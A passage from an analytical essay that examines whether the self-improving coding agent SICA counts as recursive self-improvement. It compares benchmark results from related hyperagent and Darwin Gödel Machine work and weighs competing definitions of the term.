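| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is much better evidence than anything in the SICA paper that an agent can become better at making improvements. The comparison gave the original and evolved meta-agents the same starting task agent and the same number of rounds, with five runs of each. The evolved meta-agents had also acquired features that plausibly help with any job, such as a record of how earlier versions performed and a memory of which changes had gone wrong.

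The gain is less impressive than it looks. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a meta-agent could gain a lot by fixing that one fault. SICA could similarly gain a lot by fixing its clumsy file editing. When Zhang and colleagues started from a good human-written grader, their system raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

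The evidence that improvements compound is weak. Zhang and colleagues let both kinds of hyperagent keep editing themselves for 200 rounds on the maths job. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The base models and tasks stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. All three were also fixed in SICA.

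The editable procedure had no visible advantage on coding. The system scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues argue that coding is a special case, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing its own code. If they are right, SICA may have less need for a separate improvement procedure than agents built for other jobs.

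### The case for each side

The best argument for calling SICA recursive is that its design contains the whole self-improvement loop and the main definitions don't rule out a fixed model. Good described machines that design better machines, and SICA's versions do design their successors. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) sets out criteria for a related idea, recursive self-design. It requires that an AI-driven process propose the changes and that the versions it keeps be able to start later rounds, but it explicitly does not require a system to rewrite its weights. SICA meets both of these requirements. It also uses its editing tools on its own code, so improving those tools directly affects how it makes later changes. A defender could add that faster and more accurate editing should make some difference to a job that consists largely of editing.

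Stricter readers reply that this only describes the loop and doesn't show what it achieves. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) ranks several methods that others call recursive self-improvement below that level, because the mechanism that updates them stays fixed. In SICA, the rule for choosing editors never changes, and neither does the model that generates the ideas. SICA could therefore be an ordinary search for better tools in which the latest version makes the edits. The run would look much the same even if every version were equally good at editing.

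Some readers use the strictest definition, which requires a system to change its model's weights. SICA does not meet it because its weights are fixed. Robeyns and colleagues give some support to this requirement, since they see limits to what systems can achieve by changing only their scaffold, but the fixed weights are also part of their safety case.

A swap test could settle the disagreement with readers who want a measured gain in the ability to improve. Those who require changes to the model's weights would say SICA falls short whatever the result, because it leaves the weights unchanged.
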